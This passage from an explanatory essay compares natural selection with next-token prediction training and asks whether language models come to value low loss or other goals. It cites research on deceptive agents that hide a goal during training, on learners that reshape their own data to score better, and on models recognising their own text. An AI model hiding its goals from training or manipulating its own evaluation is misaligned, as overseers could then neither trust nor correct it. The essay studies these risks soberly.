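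The proof holds for any network design, and Whitelam and colleagues tested the strictest rule on two small networks trained to reproduce a sine curve. For a network with 90 weights, single runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging separate runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The match worsened as the mutations got bigger. With a looser rule (β = 1,000), individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, and only their average agreed with it.

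But the two methods differ greatly in efficiency. In the strictest version, an attempted mutation moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average, while the mutation's total length is about σ√n for a network with n weights. The downhill part is therefore about 0.5% of the total length for 7,489 weights and about 0.001% for a billion.

Suppose engineers trained a next-token predictor by mutation, calculating the average loss over a large body of text after every change. Each trial would give them a single number, with no separate correction for each token. If the mutations were small enough, the average run would still follow the path of gradient descent on the same loss. Correcting each token separately therefore speeds up training. A predictor avoids the child's problem because its loss is a sum of terms that each depend directly on one output, whereas an act affects fitness through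 years of events.

Real evolution is further from gradient descent than this mutation scheme. Whitelam and colleagues treat one network at a time and say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of communicating networks, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Animals exchange genes when they breed, and their mutations change DNA, which affects the brain only by influencing how it grows.

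In online discussion, one side lists features that evolution and network training share. Species can adapt too closely to a niche, as models can overfit their training data, and species lose structures they no longer use, as models lose skills when training moves on to another task. The other side answers that such parallels are easy to find in hindsight, that anyone who knows a little about neural networks should rely on that knowledge instead, and that what is "simple" for a mutation is very different from what is simple for gradient descent. Both sides can be right. The parallels support the claim that selecting on results and following a gradient are related processes, but they don't justify assuming that training will find the same solutions as evolution, because those solutions depended on what evolution selected for and what it changed.

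### Correcting a goal or doing without one

Feedback on every token might correct a stand-in goal so quickly that the goal turns into a desire for low loss, or it might leave the network with no use for a goal at all.

Grammar gives a simple example of how feedback on every token could correct a stand-in goal. Suppose that partway through training a network has the goal of producing grammatical text. "The capital of Peru is Cusco" is as grammatical as the true sentence, so the goal gives the network no reason to favour "Lima". But the training text has "Lima", so the loss at that token favours that answer. Cases like this occur constantly, and each one pushes the network away from relying on grammar alone. For a similar reason, Hubinger and colleagues expected further training to remove proxy-aligned agents.

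*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, by porby, makes a broader version of this argument. Every scored token constrains the network, and a large training run imposes trillions of these constraints. As constraints accumulate, fewer sets of goals remain compatible with good performance, and those that remain match more of what the training rewarded. A program that learns a game from a single reward at the end of the game faces far fewer constraints, so many more undesirable goals remain compatible with its training.

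Feedback on every token removes any stand-in goal that often leads to worse predictions. porby accepts that it constrains behaviour on unfamiliar text much less, so a network could in principle predict extremely well in training while pursuing something else outside it. porby guesses that a predictor far from its training text would mostly produce badly calibrated nonsense and rarely pursue a wrong goal competently, but says this still needs testing.

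The case for doing without a goal is that goals help to organise intermediate steps, and a predictor whose output is scored immediately takes no such steps outside itself. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby uses "instrumentality" for the degree to which a system takes steps that it doesn't value in themselves in order to achieve something else. A program that learns a game with thousands of moves before any reward has to learn a policy that consists almost entirely of such steps. porby adds that the pure predictors he knows of never visibly act to make correct predictions more likely, so he thinks it misleading to describe them as valuing correct predictions.

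That observation is weak evidence, because a system that only gives probabilities has little opportunity to display a goal. The explanation behind it is more convincing. Like the account of pain, it starts from the fact that goals and stand-in goals are useful when acts and scores are far apart. The argument about correction instead concerns what happens to a goal that already exists. But a rough sense of grammar early in training need not be a goal, and improving it could simply produce better estimates.

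A goal could still arise. A network computes each prediction through many internal steps, and porby grants that some of these must be instrumental. In the route porby finds most plausible, part of the network comes to work under conditions more like a game with rare rewards. It learns a goal of its own, and gradient descent keeps it because it does well on some kinds of text. It then takes over other kinds of text by predicting them well too. For this to happen, the part must outperform alternatives that fit the dense constraints more closely, have enough room to plan beyond a single prediction, and hold on to its goal early on while already knowing when to hide it. porby thinks this path is hard and unnatural, though perhaps possible for an extreme enough predictor.

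One reader objected that an imitator of human conversation could imitate a committee of ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed, and that somebody could use the result to pursue plans in the real world. porby agreed. So a predictor without goals can be dangerous, but the goals belong to the people it imitates or to whoever writes its prompt. Another reader noted that token-by-token scoring isn't essential to this kind of system, because researchers train some systems that generate samples by scoring complete sequences. porby accepted that the usual method isn't fundamentally unique. He had already argued that a reward for a learning agent could be detailed enough to produce roughly the same gradients as prediction loss. The difference between a predictor and an agent trained by rewards is then one of degree, and it depends on how loosely training ties each act to its score.

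### Reasoning before the next token

Developers can restore that room. Methods such as Quiet-STaR (2024), Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP (both 2025) reward a model for reasoning before it predicts the next token of the recorded text. The model writes this reasoning itself, and none of it appears in the recorded text.

One possible reward is the improvement in the log-probability of the recorded token:

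$$r = \log p(x_t \mid \text{text}, \text{reasoning}) - \log p(x_t \mid \text{text})$$

Suppose the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.9 after it. The reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning turns to the old Inca capital and lowers the probability of "Lima" to 0.2, the reward is about −0.92. A cruder method would have the model name a single token and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

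In either case, a single reward may cover a hundred tokens of reasoning. If the reward is high, training makes the whole passage more likely, including any sentences that contributed nothing. This is a small version of the ape's problem with the fig, and it allows stand-in goals to develop. A model might learn to write long passages, or to list three possibilities every time, because those habits accompanied good predictions. Later trials will weaken a habit that doesn't help, but more slowly than ordinary prediction training corrects a wrong probability.

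The delay before feedback is still tiny compared with the one in evolution. The score arrives after about a hundred tokens, the recorded token is fixed, and nothing outside the model has to happen in between. The reasoning also concerns only one prediction, so the model has little to gain from a goal that extends beyond it. The sparse-feedback argument therefore applies only weakly, and far more to the reasoning than to the prediction that follows.

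Ordinary prediction gives a network no reason to represent the fact that it is predicting. That may change when a model is trained to reason before it predicts. Writing "the next word is probably the name of a city" may help the model keep the rest of its reasoning relevant. If so, training will favour passages that state the task. Accurate prediction then becomes an explicit aim in the text, and the sentences that follow are steps towards it.

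porby considers a more extreme version. Before giving its prediction, a system has to cross a physical environment, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters, and it suffers a penalty if it fails to predict. porby writes that its actions would fit the idea of "valuing" predictions better, and that it seems far more likely to want good predictions outside the episode than a system that simply outputs probabilities. But he is unsure whether it would in fact do so.

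A model can also write down an aim without having a lasting goal. People who solve crosswords aim at the right word for each clue, but most of them don't care about crosswords for the rest of the day. Similarly, a model that writes "I need to predict the next word" may just be stating a useful premise for one passage. It would be evidence of a goal if the model sought better predictions without being prompted to, or gave up something else to get them. The length and freedom of the reasoning probably matter a great deal, because long episodes with tools and many decisions leave much more room for a lasting goal than a hundred private tokens do.

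porby's other example changes the score itself. Developers could have a model write a long passage, ask a separate critic to judge it, and include the later scores in the training of the earlier tokens. The early tokens would then be partly a means of getting good marks later. Even with a fixed recorded text, a model trained on later scores could make an early prediction worse if that helped later ones enough, though it would have fewer ways to gain. This is closer to the long-run accuracy that Hubinger and colleagues worried about than anything in ordinary next-token training.

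### The outcome dense feedback favours

In ordinary prediction training, feedback on every token mainly favours networks with no separate goal. Stand-in goals are less likely than the human case suggests, because dense feedback removes the saving in computation that made them worthwhile for animals and quickly penalises any that often conflict with the text. But because each prediction is scored immediately, a desire for low loss would not help the network predict either, so most of the probability taken from stand-in goals should go to networks that compute predictions without wanting anything.

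Feedback on every token makes low loss as an end slightly more likely, because if a network does somehow acquire a goal of its own, fewer stand-ins will survive training. With the invented estimates used earlier, this is a reason to stay nearer 20% than 5%, but not to go above 20%. The feedback hardly changes the case for low loss as a means, since an agent that predicts well for some other reason satisfies every constraint the training text imposes. Rewarding the model for reasoning before it predicts weakens the case for no separate goal, and weakens it more as the reasoning gets longer.

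## What follows from computing the loss on the network's own output?

An animal can raise its fitness by changing its surroundings. A beaver that dams a stream, for example, creates a deep pond that keeps predators away from its young. A next-token predictor in ordinary training can't lower its loss this way, because the loss depends only on the probabilities it outputs and on a token that was already in the text before training began.

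### From scores to corrections

The last step of the network produces a score for every token on its list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $o_j$ is the score of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If token $y$ comes next, the prediction loss is

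$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log \sum_k e^{o_k} - o_y$$

Now change one score, $o_j$, by a tiny amount. The first term changes at the rate $e^{o_j}/\sum_k e^{o_k}$, which is $p_j$ again. The second term changes only if $j$ is the token that came next, and then at the rate −1. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

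The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened.

Suppose the list has only three tokens, the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second one comes next. The gradient with respect to the scores is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, lowering the first score a lot and the third a little, and raising the second. If it changed the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, the probability of the second token would rise from 0.2 to about 0.22. Training instead changes the weights that produced the scores, but it computes every weight change starting from these three numbers.

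Engineers can calculate exactly how the network's output should change to reduce the loss, because the loss is computed directly from that output. No such formula exists for fitness, which depends on years of events, including the weather and what other animals do. Selection leaves more copies of the variants whose carriers did better, without any calculation of which way a gene should change.

### Honest probabilities have the lowest expected loss

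A network trains on many texts that begin in similar ways, so the relevant loss is the average over all of them. Suppose the three tokens follow a certain phrase with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the network still assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Token | True frequency | Prediction | Loss when it occurs | Frequency × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.178 |
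| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.483 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.461 |

The last column adds up to an expected loss of about 1.122 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A network that predicted the true frequencies would have an expected loss of 1.030. No prediction can do better than that. If $q_j$ are the true frequencies and $p_j$ the predictions, the extra loss from predicting $p$ is

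$$\sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j} \;\ge\; \sum_j q_j\left(1 - \frac{p_j}{q_j}\right) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The inequality holds because $\log x$ is never greater than $x - 1$, and the two sides are equal only when the prediction matches the frequencies. The gradient, averaged over the three tokens, is $p_j - q_j$, or (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) in the example, so it is also zero only when the prediction matches the frequencies.

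The same argument works if $q_j$ are the network's own best estimates. The expected loss, calculated from those estimates, is lowest when the network outputs them unchanged. This depends on the loss being logarithmic. If the loss were simply 1 minus the probability given to the correct token, outputting the estimates in the example would give an expected loss of 0.62, while putting all the probability on the first token would give 0.5. Training on that loss would therefore teach the network to overstate the probability of the most likely token.

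Honesty here means only that the output matches the network's estimate. The estimate may be poor. The text may also be false, so a network that honestly predicts a swindler's letter will give high probabilities to lies.

### Two policies with the same output

A network that wanted low loss could choose its outputs to lower the loss, while a network with no separate goal could just report its probabilities. Both produce the same output, because the recorded token is fixed and reporting honest probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. They therefore get the same loss and the same correction to their scores, so no amount of ordinary training text can give one a lower loss than the other.

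The difference between them can only come from how easily gradient descent finds each structure. The first policy includes the redundant step of choosing an output, which counts against the network pursuing low loss as an end, but that step may take very little to encode. Hubinger and colleagues argue that nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world. Once a network has a good model, the aim of minimising cross-entropy should take almost nothing to encode.

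They use this mainly to argue against the idea that a network would pursue low loss as a means to some other goal. In one route to a deceptive agent, the network acquires a stand-in goal early, and its understanding of the training objective then improves faster than its goal does. In another, training favours simple structures, and some long-term goal is easier to encode than the intended one. Both routes depend on the intended goal being complicated. "Predict the next token" is a simple goal, unlike "satisfy human preferences", which is complicated even for a network that knows a great deal about people.

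Hubinger and colleagues point out that an honest predictor also needs a rule for which data it is predicting, including in odd cases, such as a text from a world where nobody is collecting data. An agent that wants power could do without this rule by working out, case by case, which prediction would help it most. So the simplicity argument favours honest predictors less than it first seems to. It also doesn't favour a predictor that values low loss as an end over one with no separate goal, since both need the rule.

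The objective is also short-sighted, because the loss on a token depends on that token and no later event. Hubinger and colleagues call prediction training highly myopic, "at least on its face". A model that pursued low loss as a means to some other end would have to care about the future, and training on text does not directly reward that. They add that a good predictor of people has to model long-term planning, because people plan. The model will therefore contain machinery for such planning, and gradient descent might put it to other uses, especially once developers add reinforcement learning.

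Training still corrects a stand-in goal that shifts the probabilities away from the best estimate. A stand-in goal that never changes the output can survive, but it gives training nothing to reward.

### Calculations that help with later tokens

The loss at one position depends on the network's calculations at earlier positions, but not on what it predicted there. Large language models are transformers, networks that compute lists of numbers, called activations, at each position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the calculations at later positions use the activations from earlier ones. If the loss at position 40 is high, gradient descent can also adjust the calculation at position 12 that position 40 used.

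Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a double sum. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, and those with $j > i$ favor calculations at a position that help later positions.

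Researchers already knew that activations contain information about tokens further ahead, and Wu and colleagues compared two explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that the network calculates things that are useless for the next token because they will be useful later. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help later. To test these, they trained some networks without the terms for later positions ("myopic training") and measured how much worse these networks did.

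The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing helps. The network reads a stream of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but sometimes it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A network that computes each sine in advance only has to add them. When the sum was required 10% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.016 and myopic training 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to prepare when the task requires it.

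On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. With the 124-million-weight GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A network that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to work only on its present token while reading the activations of an ordinary network that was already trained. It reached 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to have raised the ordinary network's loss by only about 0.02 per token. In a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, this preparation mattered more in the larger models.

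*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a much bigger gap. Tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two experiments' results are hard to compare because they used different networks and texts. Rofin and colleagues also seem to have blocked more of the gradient, including some that Wu and colleagues let through to the weights that control what attention reads. Their networks learned simple grammar about as well without preparation.

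They also describe how useless information can appear without preparation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place tends to be computed in others too. They found that a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares irrelevant to the next move less well than relevant ones, but still better than chance. Both preparation and shared weights contributed to this.

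Rofin and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. They found that the features with the strongest effect on later tokens, relative to the next one, often concerned code and other formal text. But those features contributed less than others to predicting tokens several places ahead. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the hypothesis that information the network computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. Being able to read a future word from a network's activations doesn't show that the network prepared it for later use.

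### Planning a rhyme

The best-known case of planning comes from a 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They also injected a planned word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

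*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) made this a stricter test. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. The paper used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models studied closely, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest consistently succeeded. Switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Multiplying the corresponding features by five in models that had failed helped them choose "an". On couplets, the larger models often found a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead.

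Other researchers have found different amounts of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs to see which ones mattered, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

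Planning ahead is compatible with honest reporting of probabilities. If 60% of texts continue the sentence about financial records with "an accountant", 30% with "a bookkeeper" and 10% with "a treasurer", the honest probability of "an" is 0.6, and the network has to take the noun into account to compute it. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a good predictor of poetry has to anticipate the rhyme too. Claude and the Qwen-3 models were also trained further after the prediction stage, which may have strengthened their planning.

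Training can reward a calculation for its effect on later predictions, so the objective is less short-sighted than the loss on a single token suggests. But it does not reward the network for choosing a prediction to make later text easier to predict, because the recorded text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

### When outputs change the data

Outside ordinary training, a predictor can influence what it is later scored on. A news site's program might predict clicks more accurately by learning its readers' tastes, or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learners pick up the second strategy.

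In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, it adds more than 0.25 to its expected loss at that step and makes the other number exactly zero at the next step, removing all uncertainty about it.

Plain gradient descent almost never learned to make the bad prediction. The gradient of a squared error depends on the difference between the prediction and the target, not on how the prediction affects the next target. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the step size. With large populations, these learners often made the bad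 prediction. The gradient still did not reflect the effect on the next target, but population-based training was copying learners that had benefited from their earlier mistakes.

The same happened in a toy simulation of a news site. Learners with the outer loop became accurate faster and also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's changes went to another, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

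An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, an agent chose between an action with a higher immediate payoff and a cooperative action that raised the next payoff. The agent used a standard method that learns the average payoff of each action, and it was set to consider only the present payoff. It still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, most of the payoffs it recorded for cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, so its own behaviour created a correlation between cooperating and higher payoffs, and it learned from that correlation.

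Population-based training resembles natural selection, since it copies whole learners according to how well they did. But this copying alone does not create an incentive to change the data. In experiments by Whitelam and colleagues, the data stayed fixed, and random mutation followed the path of gradient descent on average. The incentive appears when a learner's outputs affect its later scores and something in the training process responds to those scores. Animals have always met both conditions, but a next-token predictor that learns from a fixed collection of text does not.

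Developers of language models do use outer loops when they compare training runs and keep the settings that give the lowest loss, but they usually measure that loss on fixed text that none of the candidates has influenced. A slower loop is possible, because people publish text that models wrote and developers collect some of it to train later models. If a model made its users' writing more predictable, its successors might get a lower loss. This selection would be weak, though, because developers release few generations of models, change the data between them, and have little reason to keep a design just because the web became easier to predict after its release.

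Reinforcement learning changes the situation more directly, because it trains a model on text it has written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that prediction training gives a model no incentive to recognise its own outputs, but that later training might. They measured models' uncertainty, or entropy, on their own answers and on other models' answers to the same questions. Entropy is the loss a model should expect if its probabilities are right, and it is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even when the researchers told them all to talk like pirates. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had not had the later training, showed no such gap.

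OLMo-3, which has published versions from each stage of its training, gives some idea of when the change happens. The base version showed essentially no effect. The effect appeared after training on example answers, but only in text marked as the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it further. Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that training on examples and preferences was sufficient, because neither trains the model on what it is currently writing. Recognising one's own text is very different from trying to make it easier to predict. But a predictor trying to influence its own later scores would probably need to recognise its own text, and the prediction stage seems not to provide that ability.

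### Working out how surprising a token was

The network receives only text as input, never the loss. During training, a program calculates the loss after the network has produced its probabilities, and uses it to change the weights. Similarly, an animal never perceives its inclusive fitness, although it does feel pain and hunger, which correlated with fitness in the past.

A network can often reconstruct the loss one step late. At one position it computes probabilities for the next token. At the following position it receives that token and can use attention to read its own earlier activations. It then has the information to compute the token's surprise, which is minus the logarithm of its probability and equals the prediction loss.

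Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence that networks do this. In both the base and the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B, activations varied in an orderly way with how surprising the latest token had been. When the researchers pushed activations towards the pattern for high surprise, the model's next prediction became less certain, and pushing them the other way made it more certain. They also inserted tokens of different probabilities into the same text and found roughly the relation

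$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the earlier prediction, $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy at the next position, and $S$ is the surprise of the inserted token. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is about 0.80, which is also the expected surprise. The second token has a surprise of 1.61, about twice that, so the first fraction on the right is about 1. The first token has a surprise of only 0.36, so the fraction is about −0.56. The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the base model and for the chat model, both on web text and in conversation. But $\beta$ was strongly negative only in conversation, which means the chat model's predictions became more certain there even when a token's surprise equaled the expected surprise.

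Keeping track of how surprising a text has been helps a network predict what comes next. If the text reads "The capital of Peru is Cusco", the network has evidence that the writer may be mistaken or writing fiction, and it should spread its next probabilities more widely. The signal improves the next prediction whether or not the network cares about being surprised.

Networks also seem to represent uncertainty before they answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes simple statistical probes that read a model's confidence from its activations just before it answers. They explained 58% of the variation in the model's calibrated confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated in words. The same activations poorly predicted whether the answer was right, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model's decisions to decline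 a question followed its confidence. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared activations on pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences and found a direction that tracks ambiguity. Steering the models along it changed their judgements of ambiguity only weakly.

These signals remove one obstacle to a network valuing low loss for its own sake. The squirrel's ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could not make them desire it, whereas a predictor already computes something very close to its own loss. This is the first consideration so far that favours a network that values low loss, but it is weak. Pain became a motive because animals that avoided injury left more offspring. A predictor in ordinary training cannot avoid a surprising token, so training never rewards it for trying,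 and the signal can be useful only as information about the text.

### The goal that direct scoring leaves room for

Because the loss is computed on the network's own output, training mostly doesn't favour a separate goal. Goals help a learner choose between acts that have different consequences, and in ordinary training a prediction has no consequences beyond its own score. For the same reason, training is unlikely to produce a network that wants accuracy over the long run, since such a network would gain nothing by influencing later text. Training could still produce a network that wants low loss for its own sake, but only on the present token.

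Given the invented estimates from earlier, someone who began with a 20% probability that the network values low loss as an end could reasonably keep that figure, but should assign most of it to the narrow form of that goal. This would change if developers scored the network on text it had helped to write, or selected among networks by results that their own outputs had affected. Making text easier to predict could then improve a network's results, and humans would become a better guide to what goals it might have.

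## Does a predictor have anything like a lifetime of learning?

Natural selection shaped human wants indirectly. It changed genes, genes shaped a brain that learns, and each person's wants then developed over years of experience. This process has two levels, in which an outer process shapes a learner and the learner then acquires its own behaviour and wants. Prediction training seems to have only one level, because gradient descent changes the network itself.

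### From genes to wants

A child's fondness for her grandmother's kitchen might develop like this:

1. Over many generations, people who enjoyed sugar ate more ripe fruit and left slightly more descendants, so genes for that enjoyment spread.
2. In each child, these genes help to build taste receptors, a reward system that responds to them, and the rules by which connections between brain cells grow stronger or weaker.
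3. The child eats plum jam at her grandmother's house. The reward signal strengthens connections that were active just before, including some that recognise the house, the jar and the grandmother.
4. After a few years she wants to visit, and as an adult she wants to make jam for her own children.

Selection acted only on genes, and no gene refers to particular things people value, such as jam or grandmothers. Quintin Pope, a critic of the argument from evolution, stresses that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by acting on reward signals and learning rules. If we knew how a particular person's brain learns, what rewards it and what it has experienced, we would learn nothing more about that person's values from the brain's evolutionary history.

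Pope also objects to the usual account of contraception, in which evolution trained the human mind in one environment and the mind then misbehaved in another. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Evolution produced a kind of learner, and each person alive today has learned from modern experience. If that is right, humans are a poor example of a trained system whose goals made it misbehave when its environment changed.

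This argument has limits. People everywhere come to want sweet food, sex and company, so selection clearly had a strong influence on which wants brains acquire, even though it worked through learning. Children on the kibbutzim learned from experience which companions to avoid as partners, but they followed a rule that selection had favoured. Still, selection could not correct a want that had gone wrong in one person's head. It could only change the mix of genes in later generations, who then had to learn their own wants.

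A person learns a great deal between one round of selection and the next. If a brain adjusts its connections twice a second, it makes about 1.3 billion adjustments in those twenty years. Most of what a person has learned disappears when they die, apart from what they have taught others.

### The information funnel

An adult brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections whose strengths store much of what a person learns. Even if the genome held its maximum of 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution must specify the brain through this narrow channel, which alignment researchers call the information funnel.

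Because of the funnel, genes encode general wiring rules. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" can set millions of synapses at once, but it cannot specify which synapses will later represent a cousin. A link from sugar receptors to the reward system fits through the funnel easily, but a description of fitness for a brain with no concept of fitness does not. The funnel therefore explains part of the mismatch between human goals and fitness, because stand-in goals have shorter descriptions.

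Gradient descent has no comparable funnel. It adjusts the weights that carry out the network's thinking, and in a network with 100 billion weights, each one gets its own correction at every training step. Training can correct the mistake about Sydney and Canberra in the weights that made it, whereas selection would have to favor a gene that made brains a little less likely to learn such mistakes.

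Training also keeps what each step changed, whereas a child inherits almost none of its parents' learning through its genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple model of how much this matters. Every member of a population chooses between two actions, and a random state of the world shared by everyone determines which action leaves offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Suppose one action succeeds with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the lineage chooses it. The growth lost per generation then equals the extra loss of a network that chooses between two possible tokens and gives probability $f$ to one whose true frequency is $p$. Selection and prediction training can therefore start from the same error, and the model compares how fast each reduces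 it.

Suppose the probability changes from 0.5 to 0.6, and one person in a million already behaves in the new best way. Under selection alone, that person's descendants have a growth advantage of about 0.02 per generation, so by the model's approximation they take nearly 700 generations to crowd out everyone else. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. Suppose instead that learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and children inherit the result. The gap then shrinks by 90% within 22 generations, even if nobody behaved correctly at the start.

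Lo and Zhao compare this inherited learning to the training of an AI system. Their model assumes that learning moves in the right direction, so it covers the speed of learning but does not address its goals. In an extension closer to the human case, a lineage produces several variants of its behaviour and keeps the one that an evaluator rates best, but the evaluator has the wrong target. Producing more variants then brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on actual offspring can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Human reward signals resemble this faulty evaluator. A person can learn to be very good at obtaining sugar within a few years, and selection has had little time to respond to cheap sweets.

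### What a single level changes

If prediction training really has one level, the funnel and the built-in reward signals are both missing, and their absence has different effects.

One explanation of why humans do not value fitness depends on the funnel, so it does not apply to a predictor, which has no funnel. Gradient descent can build complex goals as well as simple ones, and it can connect them to anything the network represents. The idea that a predictor values low loss for its own sake is therefore less implausible than the human case suggests. But this is not a reason to expect that goal, because gradient descent could also build many others.

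The child came to want jam because her brain has a system that marks some experiences as good, and she learned to associate other things with them. An ordinary next-token predictor starts with random weights and has no such system, so it lacks the source of human wants. The loss also strengthens whatever led to good results, so one could argue that it does the same job and that a training run resembles one person's life more than it resembles evolution. Some researchers prefer that comparison. But the network never receives the loss as something to seek, which is a reason to think it has no separate goal.

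Both conclusions depend on the premise that a predictor has no second level, which some people dispute.

### One text as a lifetime

Language models can improve at a task within a single input text, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. If a text labels cheerful sentences with one nonsense word and gloomy sentences with another, a model can often label the next sentence correctly after a few examples.

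Defenders of the argument from evolution can therefore compare the long training stage to evolutionary history, the weights to genes, and reading one text to a life, during which the trained network does its own learning. One participant in an online discussion of Pope's views defended this comparison but noted that humans inherit their rewards and learn most facts during life, whereas a predictor learns most facts during its "history", so its knowledge of the world is mixed with whatever serves as its reward. He thought this would probably make alignment harder.

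On this reading, the outer process still tracks the inner one far more closely than selection does. Selection acts once after a person has made about a billion adjustments. In prediction training, a text of 10,000 tokens produces nearly 10,000 scores, and all of them contribute to the next change in the weights. If the inner learning began to make predictions worse, training would soon weaken that tendency.

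The learning a predictor does while reading also ends with the text. A person's experiences at five affect what she wants at forty, but an ordinary predictor keeps nothing from one text to the next except the changes gradient descent makes to its weights. A want that formed during reading would disappear when the text ended, a few thousand tokens later. Any lasting want has to be in the weights, which gradient descent changes.

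How the inner learning works matters most, because a learner with its own objective might be a better candidate for having goals.

### Gradient descent inside a network

One of the first detailed proposals came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. In the attention mechanism they studied, the network compares a query from each position with a key at every position that it can read. It then adds up the values at those positions, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query more closely. Standard attention passes the match scores through a softmax, but the simplified version in the proof, linear attention, uses them directly.

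Suppose a text contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for the number that goes with 3. A simple learner could fit a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. The loss is the squared error divided by twice the number of examples, so a gradient step of size 0.4 gives

$$w = 0.4 \times \frac{2\times 1 + 4\times 2}{2} = 2$$

The prediction is then 2 × 3 = 6. A linear attention layer can reach the same answer without ever calculating w. It uses the inputs 1 and 2 as keys, the outputs 2 and 4 as values and the number 3 as the query, with a constant factor of 0.2:

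$$0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$$

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one linear attention layer can always imitate a gradient step of this kind. They then trained such layers on regression problems with ten examples each, drawing new problems at every training step. The trained layers had the same loss as a single step of gradient descent, and still matched it on inputs of a different size from those in training. The researchers scored the networks only on the final answer, which explicitly trained them to learn from examples. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

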